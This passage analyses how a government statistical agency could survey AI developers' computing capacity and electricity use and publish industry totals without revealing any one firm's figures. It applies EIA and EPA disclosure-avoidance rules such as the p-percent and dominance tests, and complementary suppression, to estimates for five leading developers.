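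Surveying both the owners and the users of chips would count some chips twice. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The two sites together hold about 1.4 million. If SpaceX reported everything it owned and Anthropic everything it used, double-counting Colossus 1 alone would inflate the total by a fifth of SpaceX's fleet. Rental chains can also involve more firms. Google has a deal to rent about the same amount from SpaceX from October 2026, and it rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic.

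The simplest fix is to count each chip under the developer that uses it and have owners report separately what they have rented out, and to whom. An agency could then compare the two sides of each contract and find errors where they don't match. Few other figures in the field could be checked without entering a data center. The reports would also show the agency who supplies whom, so developers would probably want the strongest confidentiality pledge available.

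Even "use" can be defined in different ways. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounts, so it counts this computing for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. Including or excluding it may change a developer's figure by 10 to 25 percent. An accounting rule is a poor basis for statistics, because a new contract could change a developer's reported capacity even if the chips were used exactly as before. It might be better to count the chips a developer controls, meaning those it could reassign to research.

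Integrated companies such as Google and Meta run advertising and recommendation systems on the same kinds of chips as their language models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind accounted for between a third and two-thirds of Google's AI computing in 2025, and says it has no general definition of a "frontier AI" use. Google could presumably give an agency a much better figure, but it would need a definition first. If the agency let Google and Meta each choose their own, their answers might not be comparable.

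A firm's total computing capacity also doesn't show how much it uses to develop models and how much to serve users. About half of OpenAI's 2025 spending on compute went to research and development, according to Epoch AI, and the rest mostly to running models for customers. A developer whose products became popular might double its capacity without training anything larger. Because firms can move chips between the two uses, the split on December 31 would be a poor guide to the split over the year. Chip-hours by use would be a better measure, and they are close to what a developer already needs to estimate training compute.

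Outsiders can check capacity figures against other records. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents from its disclosed electrical power, and at 1.64 million from its reported cloud spending. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, so the close match in 2025 may be partly luck. An agency with the actual contracts should be able to make a more accurate estimate than either method gives.

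### Electricity: the planned US survey

The United States has a live proposal for a national statistical survey of only one of these quantities, the electricity that data centers use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) puts US data centers' consumption in 2023 at about 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4 percent of the national total, but that figure is a modeled estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), bases its estimates on equipment shipments and assumptions about how much power each device draws. Its projections for 2030 range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent of US electricity.

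EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026. It used web forms in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling.

Two weeks later EIA (2026) explained its plans in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had pressed for a mandatory survey. The pilots had to be voluntary because of the type of federal approval EIA was using, and their results would not be official statistics. EIA planned to run a second round in at least three more states, finish both rounds by September 30, and then develop a mandatory national survey. Senator Warren's office (2026) welcomed the plan but pointed out that the pilots covered only a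 fraction of the country's data centers.

Voluntary surveys of this industry can get few responses. Fewer than a third of data-center companies answered when a Texas agency asked about their water use (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). Mandatory surveys can be challenged in court if an agency rushes them. In 2024 EIA began collecting data on cryptocurrency miners' energy use under an emergency authorization. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued, arguing that EIA had skipped the full review and that some questions sought proprietary data. EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected, according to Utility Dive. AI developers could more easily fund a similar lawsuit, because they have far more money for lawyers than the council.

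On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, for every US data center with at least 1 megawatt of IT design capacity (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). EIA expects 1,400 respondents and a total burden of 12,200 hours, or just under nine hours each. It would collect the first data in 2027, covering 2026, and publish only aggregates. The survey would fall under CIPSEA, which would bar regulators from using the answers.

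Comments close on January 26, 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House budget office. The notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies must answer, although EIA had told Warren it was planning a mandatory survey. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots, so outsiders can't yet tell how many of the 196 companies took part or which questions they could answer.

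Electric utilities may provide a second set of figures. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would require EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing annual survey of the power industry. The same report describes a federally approved proposal for a register of large loads, in which utilities would list customers that use 50 megawatts or more. EIA could then compare a data center's report with its utility's.

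The proposed survey would be a good test of whether AI companies and their landlords will trust a statistical agency, but it would reveal much less about AI. A megawatt of IT power runs about 700 H100s, so every frontier cluster would be large enough to be included. However, the respondents would be data centers rather than developers, and the national total would include banks, streaming services and web hosting. With 1,400 respondents, the survey also wouldn't test how to publish a total from only a few.

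### The European database

The EU is further along. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year to a European database. They report each site's name, owner, location, installed power, and total and IT energy consumption. They also report water use, waste heat, renewable energy, storage capacity and data traffic.

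Operators report one item that resembles computing capacity, the sum of their servers' performance ratings, but they only have to include servers installed since the regulation took effect. If a manufacturer's rating is missing, one permitted substitute is a table of values for central processors. This suggests the measure may fit ordinary servers better than racks of AI chips, which do nearly all the computation in a training cluster. The regulation does not list the server total among the figures to be published.

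The database publishes the number of data centers, their total installed power, and their energy and water use, for each country and for the EU. It also publishes average efficiency by type and size of data center, but only if at least three data centers contribute. This minimum counts data centers, not companies, so one company could own all three. The regulation sets no minimum for the national totals, so if a country had only one reporting data center, its totals would be that site's own figures.

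The survey is compulsory, but only about 770 data centers, 36 percent of those eligible, have reported, according to Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026), and the European Commission considers only 80 percent of the data reliable. Coverage is also uneven. The Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted 335 reporting data centers in Germany, out of 529 in a commercial directory. If the 335 and the 770 refer to the same reporting round, Germany supplied more than two-fifths of the reports.

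When the response rate is only 36 percent, changes in it can outweigh the real trend. If it rose to 50 percent and the new respondents were of average size, the published total would rise by 39 percent even if no one built a data center. Gradual increases in response would affect AI compute statistics less, because an agency can follow up with ten developers by telephone, but a single refusal could remove a quarter of the total.

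The secrecy of individual filings has become a political dispute. The Commission's draft of December 2023 called for publishing the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same additional article, which would classify information about every individual data center as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the final text included it almost word for word. The article also treats the data as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on public access to documents, so the public cannot get it just by requesting it.

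Ten legal scholars told the two journalists that the clause could break EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case which figures to protect. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. According to people close to the matter, it believes internally that operators might stop reporting if it published their individual figures. That argument is weak because nearly two-thirds of operators already don't report, though that share could rise.

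In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centers, but its draft regulation on labelling the centers still describes the database as containing aggregated information (European Commission, 2026).

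The strongest legal case against the clause rests on the public's right to environmental information, which plainly covers energy and water use. It is much less clear that this right covers the number of operations in a training run. A promise to keep developers' training compute secret would therefore probably be safer than a promise to keep their electricity figures secret, which a government might have to defend in court.

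### From electricity to training compute

The first obstacle to estimating training compute from electricity use, instead of surveying firms about compute, is that chips differ in efficiency. Based on the power and speed figures in Epoch AI's documentation, 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 121,000 H100s. A developer that replaced all its H100s with GB200s could therefore gain 76 percent more computing capacity with no change in its electricity use.

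The next steps are guesses about how the developer used the chips. The table applies a low and a high assumption at each step to 100 megawatts of equipment over a full year. The efficiency figures are real, but the percentages are illustrative.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 69,000 | 121,000 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 20% | 40% |
| Operations in the year | 8.6 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^27 |
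| Share used for final training runs | 10% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The highest estimate is nearly 18 times the lowest, and the 10^26 threshold lies between them. The calculation also assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout. Training in 16-bit would halve the peak speed for the same power.

Total electricity is an even poorer starting point, because part of it goes to cooling and other support equipment. Epoch AI allows for a facility's total power to be 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power. In the German filings, average total consumption was about 1.34 times the average for IT equipment. The EU asks for both total and IT consumption, which removes this source of error, and EIA could do the same.

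Electricity is more useful as an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. If 100 megawatts of GB200s ran at their full 8-bit speed all year, which no real cluster does, they would perform about 7.6 × 10^27 operations. A developer that reported more than that from such a site would have made a mistake or counted another company's chips. An agency could detect this from the utility's meter readings without asking the developer.

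## Testing whether an industry total is safe to publish

Suppose every developer has reported its computing capacity to an agency, using the same definition. Before publishing the total, the agency has to check that nobody could use it to estimate any one developer's figure too closely. Most of the checks are simple arithmetic on the reported figures, but one depends on what officials know about the industry.

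A cell contains m firms. Their figures, ranked from largest to smallest, are x1, x2, x3 and so on, and their total is T.

| Test | The agency withholds T if |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule | m is below a set minimum, often 3 |
| Dominance rule | the n largest firms make up more than k percent of T |
| p-percent rule | x3 + x4 + … + xm is less than (p/100) × x1 |

The agency chooses the minimum and the values of n, k and p.

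### Counting firms and measuring shares

A total for one firm reveals that firm's figure, and a total for two lets each firm find the other's by subtracting its own. With three, no firm can do this alone, although two that shared their figures could still find the third's, so agencies often set the minimum at three. They need to count owners, because one company can own several data centers, but the EU's database counts data centers.

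A cell can meet the minimum and still reveal roughly what the largest firm reported, if that firm is much bigger than the others. If one firm accounts for 190 of a total of 200, an outsider who guesses 200 for that firm will be only about 5 percent too high. A dominance rule prevents this by capping the share of the total that can come from the largest firm, or from the largest two combined. If the cap for the largest firm is 80 percent, guessing the whole total will be at least 25 percent too high.

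A cap on the largest firm's share alone gives little protection against rivals. The largest firm has 60 percent of the total both in a cell of 60, 39 and 1 and in a cell of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10. In the first cell, the firm with 39 can subtract its own figure from the published total of 100 and estimate the leader's at 61, which is nearly exact. In the second, a firm with 10 would get 90, which is 50 percent too high. A cap on the combined share of the two largest firms would distinguish the cells, because that share is 99 percent in the first and 70 percent in the second.

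### What the second-largest firm could learn

The p-percent rule measures this kind of error directly. A firm can estimate the largest firm's figure, x1, by subtracting its own figure from the total. The estimate will be too high by the sum of all the other firms' figures. The second-largest firm can make the closest estimate because it has the most to subtract. Its error is x3 + x4 + … + xm, and the agency publishes the total only if that error is at least p percent of x1.

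The largest firm can estimate the second-largest firm's figure in the same way. Its error would be the same number of units and at least as large in percentage terms, because x2 is no larger than x1. In its standards manual, EIA concludes that protecting the largest respondent also protects the others in the cell.

The manual gives an example using coal production in Kansas. Five companies report 230, 62, 11, 10 and 4 thousand short tons, for a total of 317. The second-largest company can subtract its own 62 from the total and estimate the leader's output at 255, about 11 percent too high. If p is 15, the three smallest companies must together produce at least 34.5 to protect the leader's figure. They produce only 25, so EIA would print a "W", for withheld, in place of the total. If p were 10, they would need only 23, and EIA could publish the total.

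EIA tests averages in a similar way. In another of its examples, four companies sell natural gas to factories at different prices, and the published figure would be the average price weighted by volume. EIA applies the p-percent rule to the volumes because they vary most and carry the greatest risk of disclosure. The largest company sells 150,000 of the 200,000 units and the second largest sells 25,000, which leaves 25,000 for the other two. With p at 20, those two would need to sell at least 30,000 units, or 20% of the largest company's volume, so EIA would withhold the average price. An agency publishing the average share of chips that developers use for research, weighted by each developer's capacity, would have to test the capacity figures.

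The rule is subadditive, which means that if two cells each pass, their sum also passes and the agency doesn't have to test it. An agency that had cleared one total for research chips and another for chips that serve customers could also publish the combined total. But a total can pass even when some of its parts would fail.

If p is low, a cell can pass the test even when most people would consider it unsafe. In EIA's example, one firm has 85 percent of a total, a second has 5 percent, and p is 5. The remaining firms hold 10 percent, well above the 4.25 percent the rule requires, so the cell passes even though one firm dominates it. EIA's remedy is to combine rules and withhold a cell that fails either one. This cell would fail a rule that limits the largest firm to 80 percent of the total.

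### Which rules agencies use, and what they keep secret

Under its standard, EIA must apply the p-percent rule to totals from any survey whose answers it has promised to protect. It also withholds any cell with only one or two respondents. An EIA office that wants to add a dominance rule must consult the head of the agency's statistics group.

In *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews*, Kinyon (2024), a supervisory statistician at EIA, explains that the value of p varies from survey to survey and that EIA keeps it confidential. EIA runs almost 50 surveys with legally protected data, ten of them entirely under CIPSEA, a confidentiality law that limits the use of data to statistical purposes.

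The Kansas example shows the reason for hiding p. Suppose p were 10 and EIA published the total of 317. The second-largest company could subtract its own output and learn that the leader and the three small companies together produced 255. If it also knew p, it could infer that the small companies produced at least a tenth of the leader's output, because EIA would otherwise have withheld the total. The leader's output could then be no more than 255 ÷ 1.1, or about 232. The true figure is 230, so knowing p would have cut the company's error from 11 percent to less than 1 percent.

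The Census Bureau has used similar methods. It collects the Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey for EIA, and it developed a program for choosing which cells to withhold. EIA checks some of its own tables with a modified version of that program. However, Kinyon reports that the bureau has decided to stop withholding cells in the survey's 2026 round and add random noise to the data instead.

EIA's standard also lets it skip the tests if it announces the plan in the *Federal Register* and receives no substantive objection. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2003), EIA described the response to a plan to stop testing tables of electric-power data at least three years old. It had written to more than 6,000 respondents and received 19 sets of comments, nine supporting the plan and nine opposing it. Some opponents feared that rivals could easily work out a firm's figures from a total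 with few contributors, and that old figures would still be informative because many change little from year to year.

EIA compromised by dropping the tests only for types of data it no longer collected in confidence. AI developers could make only half of the opponents' argument. When capacity triples or quadruples in a year, an old figure soon becomes a poor guide to current capacity, but the total would come from fewer companies than in most industries.

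### EPA's criteria for greenhouse gas totals

The Environmental Protection Agency offers the fullest public account of how an agency builds a set of tests from scratch. For its 2014 notice on greenhouse gas data, it reviewed the methods of EIA, the Geological Survey and its own chemical safety office. It then proposed to publish a national or regional total only if the total met all of these conditions:

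- At least three facilities or suppliers with no common owner or operator contributed to it.
- No single owner or operator contributed more than x percent.
- No two owners or operators together contributed more than y percent.
- Nobody could work out a confidential figure by combining the total with other public data, or with data that owners and operators were likely to have.

EPA considers who owns the reporting facilities, and it counts partial owners. If five facilities reported a figure and one company owned all or part of four of them, EPA would not publish the total.

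EPA does not use the p-percent rule, but its two caps together have a similar effect. Suppose the largest firm could have at most 60 percent of the total (x) and the top two firms together at most 90 percent (y). The remaining firms would then have at least 10 percent, which is at least a sixth of the largest firm's figure, so any total that met both caps would also pass the p-percent rule with p at 15. These values of x and y are illustrative because EPA keeps the real ones secret.

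EPA explained in the notice why it keeps x secret. Suppose competitors knew that x was 60. One year, EPA withholds a total because the leading firm's share is slightly above 60 percent, and the next year it publishes a total of 500. If nothing else in the industry has changed, competitors can infer that the leader's share has fallen below 60 percent and that its figure is a little under 300. If x were secret, they would know only that the total now passed the test. The leader can still learn about x from its own share. If it has 58 percent of a published total, it knows that x is at least 58.

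EPA asked the public to suggest values for x and y but said it did not plan to reveal its choice. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agency is strict or lenient, or whether it has withheld a total for good reason. AI developers would have to decide how far to trust a new agency, so they might press hard to see the values it uses.

The condition on other data is the most open-ended because it has no formula, so officials have to imagine what a well-informed rival could do. For AI it could also be the hardest to meet, since outside researchers already publish estimates for each of the leading developers.

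EPA proposed separate conditions for totals that combine several products of a single company. If a supplier of industrial gases reported five gases, for example, EPA would convert them to a common unit based on their warming effect. It would then publish the company's total as long as no single gas made up more than z percent of it, where z is secret. Such a total reveals the company's overall size but not its product mix. The equivalent for AI would be to publish each developer's capacity in H100-equivalents without listing its chips. That would be very useful to researchers, but it would reveal the figure that developers most want to protect.

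### What EPA finally adopted and published

EPA took comments until July 23, 2014, and then made the criteria stricter. According to EPA's *Confidential Business Information for GHG Reporting*, a total now needs at least four unrelated facilities or suppliers instead of three. The condition on other data also covers data likely to be available to the public, as well as to owners and operators. The caps are the same as in the proposal, and x and y are still secret. An archived copy of the page shows that EPA had made these changes by January 2017. EPA lists no separate final notice but treats the criteria as settled. In an annex to its national emissions inventory, EPA (2024) confirms that it publishes only values that meet the criteria.

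Raising the minimum from three to four affects small industries most. EPA counts 91 cement plants that reported emissions for 2023 but only four plants that make soda ash, a chemical used in glass. The soda ash total can meet the minimum only if all four plants have different owners, and even then one closure would make it unpublishable.

*Publication of Certain Aggregated Greenhouse Gas Data* (Gordon and Grogan-McCulloch, 2014) lists dozens of figures that EPA considered publishing, including national production of soda ash, cement, glass, hydrogen, lead and nitric acid. Perhaps the closest to AI compute was the manufacturing capacity of chip factories, which EPA considered breaking down by wafer size and chip type. For industrial gases, the memo allowed EPA to merge several gases into one total if any of them failed the criteria alone.

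EPA has published at least one of these totals, the combined production of clinker, which is the material that plants grind to make cement. EPA uses it to calculate the industry's emissions in the national inventory. The inventory annex lists several other industries for which EPA uses reported activity data, including glass, ammonia and petrochemicals, but it doesn't mark which of those figures were confidential. It lists no use of the program's data for soda ash production, possibly because the total failed the criteria or because EPA had another source.

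Because EPA repeats the tests every year, a total that passes one year may fail the next. The same could happen to a series on AI compute. If one developer pulled far ahead, the agency would have to stop publishing the total when public interest was highest.

### Withholding a second cell to protect the first

These tests are enough if an agency publishes only one number. If it also breaks the total down by region or use, it must make sure nobody can work out a withheld figure by subtracting the published ones from the total. For example, if only one region failed EPA's criteria, EPA would withhold at least one other region's figure too. Statisticians call this complementary suppression.

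A table with both rows and columns takes more work. The figures below are invented and show computing capacity in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Region | Research | Serving customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| West | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Midwest | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All regions | 760 | 840 | 1,600 |

Suppose one developer runs all the research chips in the Midwest, so the agency must withhold that figure, 60. A reader could recover it by subtracting the Midwest serving figure, 140, from the Midwest total, 200, so the agency withholds the serving figure too. But the reader could also subtract the other two research figures, 500 and 200, from the research total, 760. The agency therefore has to withhold one of those research figures as well, along with the serving figure in the same row, because otherwise a reader could recover the research figure from the row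 total.

| Region | Research | Serving customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| West | W | W | 600 |
| Midwest | W | W | 200 |
| All regions | 760 | 840 | 1,600 |

The agency could have withheld the South's figures instead of the West's, but that would have hidden more capacity. EIA's guidelines advise choosing the fewest cells, with the smallest combined value, that will protect the confidential figure. Even so, the agency has withheld four of the six regional figures to protect one.

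EIA recommends auditing the finished table with a program that calculates the lowest and highest value each hidden cell could have. Here a reader knows that the two hidden Midwest figures add up to 200 and the two hidden research figures to 260. The Midwest research figure could therefore be anything from 0 to 200, so the true value of 60 is well hidden. If the Midwest had only 3 units serving customers, its total would be 63, and the research figure could be at most 63, only 5 percent above the true value. If the agency required a margin of 10 percent, the table would fail the audit and the agency would have to hide another figure.

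The audit also has to cover sums of hidden cells. A reader can't work out the separate research figures for the West and the Midwest, but can work out that their sum is 260. If the same developer ran all the research chips in both regions, 260 would be that developer's own total. Kinyon describes software that looks for such combinations and applies the p-percent rule to them.

A table can also help reveal figures withheld from a table published at another time. EIA warns that changing which cells are withheld between releases makes accidental disclosure more likely. If the agency withheld the West's figures one year and the South's the next, readers could use one year's table to help fill in the other. Kinyon points out that EIA's annual report on solar-panel shipments has to take account of data already published in the monthly report.

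Complementary suppression can remove much of a detailed table. In EIA's example, which shows fuel sales in four states to four types of customer, protecting four sensitive cells means withholding nine of the sixteen. An agency can merge rows instead. If it combined the West and the Midwest above, it could publish 260 for research and 540 for serving customers and leave no blanks. For an industry with five or six firms, merging would often be the better choice, but it would often leave only the national total.

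### Would a total for five AI developers pass?

No agency has filings from AI developers that it could use for such a series, but outside estimates can stand in for them. Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
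|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 |
| Sum of the medians | 6,127 | |

Epoch AI estimated these numbers from the developers' disclosures of electrical power where it could, and otherwise from financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centers. The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose laboratories share chips with the rest of the parent company.

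If the medians were the true figures, the total would easily pass. Five developers contribute, the largest, OpenAI, has 28 percent of the total, and the top two have 54 percent. The three smallest add up to 2,801, which is 161 percent of OpenAI's figure and far above the values of p in EIA's worked examples, which are between 5 and 20. If Google DeepMind subtracted its own 1,583 from the total, it would learn only that OpenAI had no more than 4,544, about two and a half times the true figure.

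The uncertainty in the estimates has little effect on this result. The least favorable case within the ranges puts Google DeepMind at its highest value and the three smallest developers at their lowest. Those three would then add up to 1,999, or 78 percent of Google DeepMind's 2,549. If OpenAI were also at its highest, the top two would have 70 percent of the total. That share could exceed a strict cap on the top two, but the total would still pass any plausible p-percent rule.

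Ownership could be a bigger problem. Google has invested in Anthropic, and EPA's example counts part ownership as common ownership. If an agency treated the two as one firm, the total would have four unrelated contributors, which is EPA's minimum. The combined firm would account for 45 percent of the total. The total would still pass the p-percent rule, because the two smallest contributors together would equal 58 percent of the combined firm's figure. But a single merger or refusal to file would leave too few firms to meet EPA's minimum.

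If a firm refuses to report, an agency may still be able to publish the total by estimating the missing figure. Under EIA's guidelines, an estimate based on the firm's previous filing counts as if the firm had reported it, because it may be close to the true figure. An estimate based only on other firms' answers reveals nothing about the missing firm, so EIA includes it in the total but ignores it when identifying the two largest respondents.

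The total would also become less safe if developers published their own figures. EIA allows respondents to waive confidentiality, but must then consider whether the total still protects those that haven't. If OpenAI's figure were public, anyone could subtract it to get the total for the other four. That total would pass, because the two smallest figures would add up to 102 percent of Google DeepMind's. If Google DeepMind's figure were public too, the remaining total would still pass, but the only figure protecting Anthropic's 1,190 would be SpaceXAI's 615, which is 52 percent of it. If Anthropic then published as well, Meta and SpaceXAI could each calculate the other's figure exactly. Good outside estimates can weaken the protection in a similar way, even if no developer publishes its figure.

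### Cells that would fail

A breakdown of the same total would be much harder to publish safely. For example, an agency might want separate subtotals for the developers that rent their capacity (OpenAI and Anthropic) and the three that mostly own it. The table compares these subtotals with the full total and with an invented industry whose five firms have 80, 12, 5, 2 and 1 units.

| Cell | Firms | Largest firm's share | Top two firms' share | Remainder as share of largest firm |
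|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five developers | 5 | 28% | 54% | 161% |
| Developers that own | 3 | 50% | 81% | 39% |
| Developers that rent | 2 | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| Invented industry | 5 | 80% | 92% | 10% |

The subtotal for renters fails every version of the threshold rule. If the agency published 2,933, OpenAI could subtract its own 1,743 and find that Anthropic had 1,190.

The subtotal for owners covers three firms, which meets EIA's minimum but not EPA's, and it would pass the p-percent rule at 20. But even an agency that considered it safe couldn't publish it alongside the industry total, because readers could subtract 3,194 from 6,127 to get the renters' 2,933. The agency would have to choose one, and most readers would prefer the total.

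The invented industry has as many firms as the real one, but its total is much less safe to publish. The second-largest firm can subtract its 12 units from 100 and estimate the leader's figure at 88, 10 percent above the true 80. With p at 15, the three smallest firms would need at least 12 units combined to protect the leader's figure, but they have only 8. With p at 5, they would need only 4, so the total would pass unless the agency also capped the largest firm's share.

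AI is still far less concentrated than that. If the other developers added no capacity, OpenAI's would have to grow nearly 11-fold from its estimated level at the end of 2025, to about 18.7 million H100-equivalents, before the total failed the test with p at 15. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to that date. The total is safe mainly because the other developers have been growing quickly too, so an agency would have to check each year that they still were.

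## Publishing a distribution when there are few firms

The five developers' total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents doesn't show how concentrated the compute is. Each developer could have about 1.2 million, or one could have 4 million and the other four about half a million each. The total would pass the p-percent rule with p at 15 in either case, but a legislator worried about concentration would want to know which was closer to the truth.

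### Medians, maxima and unnamed values

Statisticians usually describe a spread by giving the smallest value, the largest, the median and the quartiles (the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list). Nobody can tell whose answer is the median when there are thousands of respondents, but when there are only five, each of these figures is the value one firm reported.

Suppose the five developers' filings matched Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025. OpenAI's figure would be the maximum, Anthropic's the median and SpaceXAI's the minimum. Meta's and Google DeepMind's would be the quartiles, as spreadsheets commonly calculate them. An agency that published all five statistics would therefore publish every developer's figure, though without names.

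Adding a sixth developer wouldn't make the median safe to publish. With six, the median would be the average of the third- and fourth-largest figures, so either of those firms could double it and subtract its own figure to get the other's. The mean is safe to publish whenever the total is, because it is just the total divided by the number of firms, but it adds no information about the spread.

Leaving out the names protects firms only if readers can't work out which firm each value belongs to. For each of the five values, in thousands of H100-equivalents, the table lists the developers whose 90 percent range in Epoch AI's estimates includes it.

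| Unnamed value | Developers it could belong to |
|---|---|
| 1,743 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| 1,583 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta |
| 1,190 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta |
| 996 | Anthropic, Meta |
| 615 | Meta, SpaceXAI |

SpaceXAI's range includes only the smallest value, 615, so a reader could tell that value was SpaceXAI's. Of the 120 ways to match the five companies to the five values, only six fit the ranges. An outsider still couldn't be sure which company had the median.

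The developers could match more of the values to companies, because each knows which value is its own. Google DeepMind would recognize its 1,583 and conclude that the 1,743 was OpenAI's. Anthropic would recognize its 1,190, which leaves Meta as the only match for 996. These conclusions could be wrong, since a 90 percent range misses the true figure one time in ten. If the errors were independent, all five ranges would contain the true figures only 59 percent of the time. But rivals probably have better information about one another than Epoch AI does.

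### EIA's review of uranium inventories

EIA has had to decide how finely it can break down statistics on a small industry. The Ad Hoc Utilities Group, which represents most US nuclear generators, asked EIA for more detail on uranium inventories. The White House budget office renewed the uranium program for only one year and told EIA to study the request.

The budget office was skeptical of the U.S. Energy Information Administration's (EIA) concerns about confidentiality. It couldn't see how a figure for a group of at least eight firms would identify one of them, or why an industry group would ask for a table that exposed its own members. It wanted EIA to show where confidentiality was the obstacle and to give examples of tables that would work. EIA met the utilities' group in September 2024 and, after a long review, gave the group options.

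EIA's *Disclosure Analysis Review Report* (2025) tested groupings of 43 respondents. The finest grouping had seven groups of five firms and one of eight, and split each group's inventory into four materials: uranium concentrate, natural and enriched uranium hexafluoride (the compound that enrichment plants process), and finished fuel. Too many of the resulting 32 cells failed EIA's tests, presumably because a group of five may include only one or two large holders of a given material. After complementary suppression, EIA might have had fewer figures to publish than before.

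It then considered two versions with six groups, five of them with seven firms and one with eight.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | All materials combined | Four materials shown separately |
| Cells | 6 | 24 |
| Cells EIA could publish | All | Some, varying from year to year |
| Effect on existing tables | None noted | EIA would have to withhold some national figures it now publishes |

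EIA expected Option A to give a consistent series over many years. It warned that Option B would have many gaps, which would probably grow because the 2023 inventories it had tested were the highest on record. The industry preferred Option B anyway, and EIA recommended it.

In response to the utilities' other requests, EIA agreed to print the number of respondents in each group and the group's percentage of the total, because neither adds any disclosure risk once the cell itself is safe. It declined to add the number of reactors, which it thought could give a misleading picture of how firms manage their inventories. It also refused to adjust each firm's inventory for its refueling cycle, because reactor schedules are often confidential and EIA would have had to make assumptions about them.

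EIA planned to publish the Option B table in 2026, "if resources allow", but the contents page of its *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) doesn't list it. The report does have a table closer to Option A. This table divides the inventories of all owners, with all materials combined, into nine groups ranked by size, but doesn't give the number of firms in each group. EIA's *2024 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2025) has the same table for the year before, so readers can compare the two years.

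| Share of US commercial uranium inventories | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (largest) | 45% | 44% |
| Group 2 | 23% | 24% |
| Group 3 | 13% | 13% |
| Groups 4 to 9 | 19% | 19% |

Even this coarse table shows that inventories are concentrated and that the concentration barely changed. Readers couldn't learn that from a table in which different cells were blank each year. One weakness of the comparison is that the 2024 column uses preliminary data. EIA later cut the 2024 total from 167 million pounds to 156 million, but its new report gives the ranked groups only for 2025. An AI agency should reissue the old groups whenever it revises the total.

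Utilities may have good reason to prefer detail, for example to compare their own stocks of each material with other firms'. For AI compute, continuity seems more valuable. The main public questions are how fast compute is growing and whether it is becoming more concentrated, and answering either requires publishing the same cells every year.

### Five, ten or fifteen developers

The more firms an agency requires in each group, the fewer groups it can publish. The table compares minimums of three firms, four (EPA's minimum) and seven (the minimum EIA used in its six-group options).

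| Respondents | Groups of at least 3 | Groups of at least 4 | Groups of at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 43 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

With five developers, even the loosest minimum group size allows only one group, which is the total. If the share of the three largest were also published, a reader could calculate the combined compute of the other two, Meta and SpaceXAI. On Epoch AI's estimates, the three largest have 74 percent and the other two have 1,611,000 H100-equivalents between them. Meta and SpaceXAI could each subtract their own figure from that to find the other's.

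With six respondents instead of five, the agency could publish the three largest and the three smallest as separate groups. The sixth firm would have to be large enough to hide Meta's figure from SpaceXAI. With p at 15, it would need at least 15 percent of Meta's 996,000 H100-equivalents, or about 149,000.

A survey of large developers could expect about 15 respondents at most, since BIS estimated that no more than 15 would exceed its proposed thresholds. If the agency divided them into five groups of three, one merger would force it to redraw the groups and break the series. Three groups of five would withstand mergers better. Larger groups have helped EIA in its table of uranium prices. When the number of purchasers fell from 26 in 2023 to 22 in 2025, EIA kept its four groups by shrinking them from six or seven firms to five or six.

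### Counting models above a threshold

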